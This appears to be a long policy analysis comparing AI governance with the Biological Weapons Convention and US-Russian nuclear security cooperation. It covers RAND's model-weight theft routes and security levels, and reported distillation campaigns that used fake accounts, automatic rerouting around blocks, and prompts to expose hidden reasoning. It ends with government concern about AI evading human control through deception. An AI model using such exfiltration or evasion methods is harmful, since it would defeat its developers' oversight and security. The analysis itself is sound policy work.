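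Their report describes a practice inspection that the Netherlands and Canada ran jointly at a large vaccine plant, and another that Britain ran at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets, a finding that deserved more attention than it got. These were exercises among allies, so they provide little evidence about how a visit by a rival would go, but they do weaken the claim that inspection is incompatible with industry.

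Negotiations on a binding protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) described the core of the draft as a system in which states would declare relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and a party could demand a challenge investigation where it suspected a breach. Supporters wanted governments considering a breach to be less sure they could hide it, though they did not expect to catch every violation.

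The United States rejected both the draft and the negotiating format in July 2001. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who put the American case, later said that such arrangements would "increase the spectre of biological warfare" because they failed to confront the real problem, by which he meant states that were already cheating. He named several of these states at the Convention's review conference in November 2001. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) reports that some delegates suspected the United States had another motive, to avoid questions about undisclosed biodefence work. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also recorded several secret American biodefence projects in this period and raised the question of their legality.

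Much of this dispute was about whether an imperfect check is better than none. Kelly's experience supports part of the American position. Russian hosts had deceived experienced visitors, and he doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. But nothing replaced the protocol. Less than two hours before the review conference was to close, the American delegation demanded an end to the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. By the following autumn Washington also opposed the yearly follow-up meetings it had proposed.

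Instead of inspections, the Convention's parties have yearly declarations about their laboratories and past programmes, known as confidence-building measures. These are politically but not legally binding, and the British government concluded in 2002 that this had limited their success. A small Implementation Support Unit organises the Convention's meetings but has no power to inspect.

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The difference is partly physical. A Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas put his country's chemical arsenal in the thousands of tons, which is hard to hide and which inspectors can count as it is destroyed. A biological arsenal can be regrown from a small sample. The chemical inspectors also work from lists of named substances,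 a kind of list the biological experts had struggled to agree on.

### The working group and the AI proposal

In 2022 the parties returned to the subject and set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group decides by consensus, and its seven topics include verification. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and added a session the following February.

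By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates what was settled, because provisional agreement lapses if the whole report fails. The remaining disputes were among the hardest. American delegates raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse. Much of the verification text concerns what a further working group should discuss, so even if the report were agreed, more talks would have to take place before any inspections.

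The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the Convention had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group reports to a review conference in 2027.

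In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. AI would suit some of the 21 measures quite well. Software could read scientific papers in every language, compare declarations with trade records and flag unusual patterns in satellite images, at a scale that was impossible in 1993.

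AI is poorly suited to the on-site measures. An AI system might have picked out the Leningrad institute as suspicious, but someone would still have had to go in and ask about the salt. Other governments would also want to know who had built the system and whose intelligence it relied on. If the United States used its own system to accuse Iran or Russia, the accusation would probably meet the same disbelief as Bolton's did in 2001, unless other governments could examine how the system reached its findings.

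### Lessons for an agreement on AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Three weeks earlier, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis 2026) had called proposals for this kind of international agreement "disconnected from reality".

A ban on designing biological weapons with AI would add little to international law on its own, because the Convention defines a weapon by its purpose and so already covers one designed with a chatbot. On the four-step scale, the Convention's parties share a definition and have accepted a serious duty, but they cannot check one another's compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, violated it from the day it came into force. The current AI texts are weaker than the Convention,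 because they mostly name the danger, and a government that ignored it would not be breaking any promise.

The case for an unverified ban is that it can still change behaviour. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, notes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, since many states may have rejected the weapons because, like Washington, they thought them unpredictable.

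The comparison is weakest on who might cheat. The Soviet programme was a state's secret bid for military advantage, whereas the AI texts are mainly about terrorists and criminals, whom no government wants to help. Governments therefore have less reason to deceive each other about safeguards on commercial models. This reasoning does not apply to models a state might build for its own military laboratories, which the AI texts barely discuss.

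Inspection might also be easier for AI than for biological weapons. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, while there are thousands of biological laboratories, and evaluators can repeat the same tests on a model. But a company could submit a safer model for testing than the one it uses, much as Soviet officials tidied their institutes before foreign visitors came. Even honest results would be open to dispute, because the science of measuring uplift is unsettled.

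Commercial secrecy would obstruct AI inspections in almost the same way. An AI company has at least as much reason as Pfizer had to fear a rival's experts on its premises, and the Pfizer visits turned the pharmaceutical industry against inspection before the protocol existed. Governments that want checks on AI models could instead follow the Dutch, Canadian and British trials by running practice inspections with willing companies and publishing what the inspectors could and could not see.

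## Theft of model weights

An AI company that let foreign inspectors in would worry most about its model weights, because training is the expensive part of making a model and someone who copies the finished weights skips that cost. RAND (2024), a study of weight theft that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still have to pay for computers to run the model, which RAND estimates at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and would need to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

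Theft also takes a model out of its developer's control. While customers use a model over the internet, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses these controls over a stolen copy. The thief can retrain the copy until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. The cases were Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaked through people to whom the companies had given access.

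### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights in nine groups. Many are ordinary crimes, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, bribing one, or planting a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer. Others, such as reading a machine's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions or a military takeover, need a state's resources. The researchers judged that eight of the 38 were feasible only for the strongest attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

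They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that require a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying |
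| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

At SL3, a laboratory has to assume that an employee may try to steal the weights. It keeps them on dedicated, centrally managed machines and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. Staff sweep the premises for hidden devices and set decoys to catch intruders. An outside team of elite hackers who know the system's design attacks it to test its defenses. The laboratory also limits how many requests each account can make, because a determined customer can learn a lot about a model from its answers.

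The size of the weights helps defenders, because a frontier model fills terabytes while the answers it sends to customers are short pieces of text. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware around it limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief who captured the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy the model. RAND places hardware limits of this kind at SL4, but some of its experts thought them an extremely useful defence, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate customers.

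At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the laboratory needs them to serve customers. Nobody gets near them unsupervised. The laboratory buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. It has eight independent layers of protection, compared with two at SL3. The model takes the same time over every answer, because timing differences can leak information.

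RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Part of the difficulty is commercial, since a model that serves the public has to be online. The experts disagreed about the top of the scale, with some believing that SL3 would be enough against any attacker and others believing that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, although the lower two had broad support.

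Companies have adopted RAND's terms. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. Anthropic said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly matches SL3, but this describes the company's aims and is not an outside assessment.

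The laboratories' security levels in 2026 are harder to establish. A speaker in the talk *Security*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but warned that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". If the estimate still holds, leading companies can keep out most opportunists and some organised criminals, but probably not a determined intelligence service. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt, according to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

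### Guidance from allies, the EU and China

The most detailed government advice came out in April 2024, a month before RAND's final study, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the heading "Protect model weights", the seven agencies recommend storing weights in an isolated vault and disabling unneeded communications hardware. Elsewhere they advise requiring two people to act together to gain access, encrypting the weights, and holding the keys in tamper-resistant hardware.

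The agencies write that weights "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites", and RAND's researchers use almost the same phrase. The guidance does not cite RAND, but RAND had published an interim report in 2023, so the agencies' staff had probably read it. They did not adopt RAND's security levels, and they wrote for organisations that run a model someone else developed, such as a bank with a licensed model on its own servers. For companies that train models, the agencies pointed to guidelines on secure development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had led the year before.

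In their voluntary code of conduct of October 2023, the G7 governments asked AI developers to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and mentioned securing model weights as one example. They left developers to decide how much protection is enough.

The EU Code of Practice is more demanding. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must state which attackers they intend to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. They must also keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final text dropped the name but describes much the same attackers, so the European drafters and RAND, a think tank with close ties to the American defence establishment, set similar standards.

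The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also recommends that data centres for military and intelligence AI be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states, the class of attacker RAND uses to define its Security Level 5 (SL5). Neither recommendation requires private laboratories to meet any security level.

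The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, also lists the theft of a model's parameters as a risk, mainly because it would infringe intellectual property and expose business secrets. American officials treat such theft as a threat to national security.

### Open models and the withdrawn export rule

Guarding weights makes sense only if the developer wants to keep them private, and many governments would rather see them published. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states counted open AI models among "digital public goods". According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all of China's models are open because its companies want businesses at home and abroad to build on them. The Trump administration also wants American open models, citing their "geostrategic value" in its Action Plan.

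The United States has tried and abandoned a general control on weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the spread of AI that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rule largely exempted companies based in about 18 allied countries. It also exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. Officials argued that it would stifle American innovation and insult dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier.

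On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and the company took Fable off the market. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable but limited Mythos to approved American users, MacCarthy and Schonander report. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) attributes the episode to a hacking incident linked to China. The order governed who could use the models, so it did not make laboratories' servers more secure.

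The same article reported that the US government was considering limits on American firms' use of Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The administration could therefore restrict foreign open-weight models while promoting the export of American ones.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy a model without accessing its weights, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the NSA accepts that the technique is legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes. Distillation is a weaker form of copying than theft because the copier still has to train a model and ends up with an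 imitation. RAND included it among the 38 routes because its study covers mimicking weights as well as removing them.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each announced that they had been targets of copying. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. In an April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

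The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. They said requests were routed through fake accounts and resellers that strip out identifying data, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to describe how it had reached an earlier answer, which would expose reasoning the provider meant to keep hidden. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

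They were more careful about Beijing's role, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" but not that the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web. The accusation is detailed enough to be hard to dismiss, but much of the evidence presumably comes from the records of American companies that compete with the firms they accuse.

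The agencies' suggestion that providers could quietly give worse answers to suspected copiers also has drawbacks. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would have no way to know. The practice also makes a provider harder for foreign governments to trust, including friendly ones.

### Whether a lead of a few months is worth guarding

A thief gains little by stealing the best closed model if anyone can download one nearly as good. Tom Uren makes this claim in the title of his article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He notes that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the five allied countries behind the 2024 guidance warned about AI-assisted attacks. He takes this to mean that they no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

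Recent measurements give this argument some support. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap is larger for some skills, including hacking. On 16 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, had estimated four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* also compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.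 One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

The claim is right for some attackers. A criminal who needs only what the leading models could do last summer does not need to break into a laboratory. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Regulators have conceded the point too. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model can be downloaded, much as the withdrawn American rule did.

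A few months can matter a great deal when defenders use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. It instead gave access to selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, so that they could repair their systems first. Anyone who had stolen the weights that week could have used the same abilities before the repairs were done. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the British institute's warning that a shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare. Epoch AI's researchers showed how little time attackers can need by using GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at about $1,000 per attack.

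The published gaps are also between open models and closed models that the public can use. A thief inside a laboratory could take an unreleased model, which would be further ahead of open models. Such a model would be most useful to a rival state, which wants to be first and has the computers to run it. Weight security therefore matters more against spies than against criminals, yet the laboratories seem to have prepared mainly for criminals.

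The small gap may depend partly on copying. Moonshot and Z.ai, which make the leading open models, are on the American list of accused companies. If distillation helped them keep up, better protection would widen the gap and make closed weights more worth stealing. Moonshot credits the progress of its K3 model to its own architecture, according to a commentary by She Zongming (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"). She Zongming adds that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had tightened their defences. This is some evidence for Moonshot's claim, though the company could have trained on data it collected earlier.

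### Where allies and rivals stand

The five allied governments have clearly taken the first step on the scale and part of the third. They recommend the same safeguards, but they have not agreed to run a common test of a laboratory's defences or to warn one another of an attempted theft. They skipped most of the second step, because their joint guidance does not settle which models need protection or which attackers a laboratory should be able to stop. RAND's security levels would be an obvious way to fill that gap, for example by requiring SL3 for any model that passes an agreed test of hacking ability.

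The EU's binding duties apply to developers, who answer to the AI Office. No allied government has agreed to let another check the security of its laboratories, so even allies have not taken the fourth step.

The United States and China have barely reached the first step. Officials in both countries name the theft of models as a danger, but US officials mean theft by China, which the Chinese government denies. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, notes that less than three weeks after the September accusation, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and kept the accusation out of them. The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed that the two governments define red lines covering model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the talks can achieve for now.

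The American and Chinese governments share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, the aim Scott Bessent announced after the May summit. A similar concern led American and Russian specialists to work together on guarding nuclear material after 1991, but both countries had large stocks to protect. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their leading models, so they have far fewer weights to protect, and Beijing would gain less than Washington from an agreement to guard them.

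## American and Russian work to secure nuclear material, 1991 to 2014

From 1991 to 2014, American specialists helped Russia guard its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state or terrorist group could use to make a nuclear bomb. This work is the closest precedent for rivals protecting a dangerous asset together.

### How the Americans got in

The Soviet system for guarding nuclear material depended on controlling people. The KGB watched everyone who handled it, the borders were closed, and nuclear workers had the best that Soviet society offered. Little of this outlasted the Soviet Union. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard scholar who worked on the problem in the Clinton White House, lists the resulting weaknesses in his chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021): holes in fences, padlocks that ordinary bolt cutters would open and wax seals that a thief could easily fake. In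 1992 a worker at a plant called Luch stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time over several months, and nobody noticed.

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the United States help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed their bill in December 1991. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, started slowly. Congress provided no new money at first and wanted the Defense Department to buy American equipment, while Russian officials refused to let Americans into any building that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The first joint plan, in 1993, covered only low-enriched uranium, which is no use for a bomb.

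Weapons scientists broke the deadlock. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had visited the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov in February 1992 and been alarmed by how poorly it protected its nuclear material. He proposed that American and Russian laboratories sign contracts directly with each other, buy Russian equipment where it made sense and be flexible about access. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow signed such a contract with Sandia National Laboratory in October 1994, according to the National Academies. By December the partners were showing visitors a new security system at the institute's Building 116. The building held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and weeds had almost covered its fence. American spending on this work rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997.

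In his *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a history by the scientists involved, Hecker argues that joint research built the trust that made the later security work possible. Other episodes support this, though he is defending his own project. In September 1998 Byron Gardner of Sandia met a Russian admiral in a Moscow bar, without authorisation, and suggested working together to guard the navy's warheads. The admiral thought the idea too sensitive to discuss by phone and promised an email containing only "da" or "nyet". The answer was "da", and other branches of the Russian armed forces later followed the navy's example.

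### What the teams did at a site

Some of the money paid for work at Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons design institute in the Urals. *Progress and Future Plans for MPC&A at Chelyabinsk-70* (Tsygankov, Churikov and colleagues, 1999), a paper by Russian staff and American specialists, describes this work on material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). The two sides first studied the site's weaknesses together, then started with one group of buildings, which held three research reactors and their stores.

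The physical defences were conventional. The teams installed an alarmed fence, hardened doors, and metal grilles on the lower windows, connected to a vibration sensor. Anyone entering had to pass through a booth that read their card and hand shape. At key exits, radiation detectors called portal monitors checked people and vehicles for hidden nuclear material.

Fences do little to stop theft by an employee with a pass, so the teams also built an accounting system. A site can only discover a theft if it knows how much material it should have. Staff weighed containers on new scales and measured the contents with a neutron counter without opening them. They put bar codes on the containers and closed them with numbered seals that would show tampering. The institute received more than 30,000 seals in one year. Software recorded where the material was, so administrators could investigate when a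 physical count did not match the records.

Institute staff attended more than twenty classes and workshops, and specialists from Pantex, an American weapons plant, advised on maintenance. The need for this training and advice became obvious during Russia's 1998 financial crisis, when some sites lost power to their alarms because of unpaid electricity bills and guards left their posts to look for food in the forest. American officials sent generators and winter uniforms, and began to focus much more on whether Russia could keep the new systems running.

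### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

American officials had to show Congress that Russia had installed the equipment, but Russian security officers had spent their careers keeping American spies out of the buildings involved. Russian experts also visited nearly all the main sites of the American weapons complex, which made the arrangement less one-sided than it looked, but visits alone could not resolve the conflict over access.

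The two sides agreed to keep a camera under joint seal in a locked box some distance from warhead storage sites. When American auditors came, a Russian officer took the camera inside and photographed the new fences and sensors for them to study afterwards. If the Americans needed proof that a photograph was recent, they handed the officer an unusual object to include in it. At the more sensitive buildings of Chelyabinsk-70, the auditors also relied on video, photographs and written certificates.

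These methods got American-funded equipment into the plants where Russia assembled and took apart its warheads. After 1997, new managers at the US Department of Energy refused to fund any project that Americans could not inspect in person, because they worried that Russia might divert the money. This permanently ended the work at those plants. Bunn thinks the managers betrayed Russian experts who had taken risks to get the compromise approved. He helped build the earlier arrangement, so he is not neutral, but the stricter rule did leave the plants less well protected and the Americans knowing less about them.

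In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, worked on ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held what its owner had declared, but an exact measurement could reveal how the weapon was designed. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the solution that the three parties' scientists worked on.

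The container goes into a shielded chamber, where detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays it gives off. A simple computer with no hard drive then checks whether there is plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold. The inspector sees only a yes or a no. Shielding and one-way data links, together called an information barrier, keep all other information inside. If anyone tries to break in, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the computer's memory.

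The inspector still has to trust a machine that hides its workings and that its owner could have rigged. The scientists therefore gave it an open mode that shows inspectors all the data while it measures unclassified plutonium, and kept the security circuits separate from the measuring equipment so that it would work the same way in both modes. At a demonstration for Russian visitors in the summer of 2000, American scientists measured two unclassified samples openly and then a real weapon component behind the barrier. The visitors chose one of the samples to be measured again behind the barrier, to see whether the answer changed.

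Langner and colleagues also reported that both American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see the cause. Unclassified samples also cannot fully stand in for the secret material. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over six years, but the governments ended the effort before inspectors could use the method. Scientists demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

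### Results in numbers

The Nunn-Lugar programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads across the former Soviet Union by the end of May 2013, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran much of the programme. The programme had also upgraded security at 24 weapon storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left.

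The US Energy Department spent more than $1 billion on securing nuclear material, mainly at 25 Russian sites, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, puts the total at nearly 150 sites in Russia, including places that stored weapons as well as material. GAO found that the teams had completed many, but not all, of the planned upgrades. At one site, several kilometres of fencing, towers and sensors were unfinished when cooperation ended.

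Hecker writes that nobody stole, sold or diverted a Russian nuclear weapon, and that losses of material were minimal. This is strong evidence about weapons, which are hard to lose without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence about material, because undetected thefts matter most and accounting before the upgrades was so poor that some early losses may never be discovered.

The largest reduction in material came from a commercial deal. In the summer of 1992, according to *Energy from Bombs*, American officials drafted a proposal to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons. The two governments signed a 20-year agreement in February 1993. Russian plants diluted the uranium to a level that was useless for bombs but suitable for power stations. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*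 (2013). The US nuclear security agency NNSA monitored the process and said the 500 tonnes was equivalent to about 20,000 weapons.

Both sides had ordinary reasons to keep the uranium agreement. It brought Russia's nuclear industry cash and jobs when people feared that its scientists would sell their skills (The Moscow Times, 2013). It also supplied about a third of the enrichment that American power companies needed for their reactor fuel, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* (Thomas, 2013) notes that transparency rules applied in American plants too. Of all the arrangements between the two countries on nuclear material, this one reached the fourth step of the scale most clearly, because Russia accepted a specific duty and American monitors could check that it was met.

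### How the cooperation ended

Cooperation had become harder well before the break. Russia's economy recovered, its security services gained influence, and the most urgent repairs were finished. As American spending at each site shrank, Russian officials had less reason to admit visitors, and some saw access without money as "nuclear tourism". In October 2012 Russia indicated that it did not want to renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement, which expired in June 2013. The two governments moved the remaining work to another treaty, but Russia showed little interest in signing new contracts.

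After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Obama administration's sanctions halted cooperation on nuclear energy. That December, Russia ended nearly all the security work. Hecker criticises Washington for treating the energy work as a favour to Moscow, and Moscow for treating the security work as a favour to Washington, when both countries needed all of it.

The cooperation was durable by the test of lasting ten years and surviving one political crisis. It lasted more than two decades and continued after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. But that durability did not protect it from a worse crisis, which came when Russia no longer needed the money.

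Some work survived the break. In January 2015 the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom told the news agency TASS that cooperation would continue. But the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* described at the time how the remaining work was with Russia's nuclear regulator, with a few institutes outside Rosatom's control and on a handful of unfinished projects. The two countries also kept returning Russian-made uranium from reactors in other countries. In October 2016 Russia suspended a separate research agreement and ended joint work on converting research reactors (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016)).

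The fences, scales and trained staff remained at the Russian sites after the Americans left, but by 2020 GAO could find little information about conditions there. Outside experts told its auditors that Russia had probably kept up its defences against armed attackers but was doing too little about theft by employees, which the accounting systems were meant to address.

### The convention that stayed in force

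The multilateral counterpart is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980. It begins by defining nuclear material down to the proportions of particular isotopes, a definition reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026). The original convention mainly protected material during international transport. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, governments decided after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that this was too narrow.

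Parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment in July 2005 that covers nuclear material in domestic use and storage, as well as nuclear facilities. It did not come into force until May 2016 because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it first. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties. They must set up "appropriate" protection and share information about sabotage, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

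The word "appropriate" lets each state judge its own defences. The IAEA publishes detailed but non-binding recommendations on physical protection, and the convention has no inspectors to check whether states follow them. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. The physical protection convention did not fund security improvements in Russia, but it remained in force when the bilateral work collapsed because it required little cooperation between any two governments.

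### What a deal on model weights would lack

When uranium is stolen, a good inventory will eventually show the loss, even if a guard was asleep or an employee lied. An inventory can't reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. The nearest substitutes are logs of who opened the files and limits on how much data can leave the building, which work rather like portal monitors at nuclear sites. Both have to catch the theft as it happens, and neither can show later that no copy exists.

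Nothing like the uranium purchase is available for AI models. Once a plant has diluted weapons uranium, the uranium cannot be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it again, which takes a large industrial plant. A government that deleted a model could keep a copy on a hidden drive, and no monitor could rule that out.

Russia also needed the money. Its laboratories admitted Americans partly because they could not afford fences or, at times, wages, and Russian interest faded as the country recovered. China does not need American money to guard its computers. Bunn and the specialists whom GAO interviewed expect any future nuclear cooperation with Russia to be between equals, with less money and more exchange of methods. A deal with China would have to start on those terms, without the decade of generous funding that made the visits worthwhile for Russia.

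The United States and Russia both feared that a third party would steal nuclear material. Neither was trying to steal the other's plutonium, since each already had far more than it needed, so better locks in Russia cost the United States only money. With frontier AI, Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so advice on how laboratories defend their weights could help those companies get past the defences.

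The information barrier looks more transferable, because it was designed for parties who distrust each other. A device or a neutral team could in principle test a laboratory's defences and report only whether they met an agreed standard. But the nuclear scientists had three physical properties to measure, and no comparable measurement exists for a network's resistance to a foreign intelligence service. The result would also be more sensitive than one for a single plutonium container, because a rival would learn from a failure where to break in. Governments that already share intelligence could accept that risk more easily than the United States and China could.

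## Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control can begin with an AI system doing something nobody intended, whereas biological misuse and the theft of model weights both require a person who means harm. Alan Turing raised the possibility in a 1951 lecture, and for about seventy years it was discussed mostly by researchers, philosophers and novelists. Governments began including it in official texts in 2023, and in the summer of 2026 they had a real incident to debate.

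### From research papers to official texts

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments linked "issues of control" to alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what people want. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that listed evading human control through deception as one of the abilities that make a model dangerous, along with helping with weapons and hacking. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His Action Plan of July 2025 still recommends research on controlling AI systems, but its main stated reason is reliability, since the military cannot depend on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict.

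The British government continued to worry about loss of control. At the Bletchley summit it announced the International AI Safety Report and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. In his annual speech in October 2025, MI5 head Ken McCallum said the service had to think about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight, though he added that he was not forecasting a film plot. MI5 deals with spies and terrorists, so it was notable for its head to discuss a danger with no human culprit.

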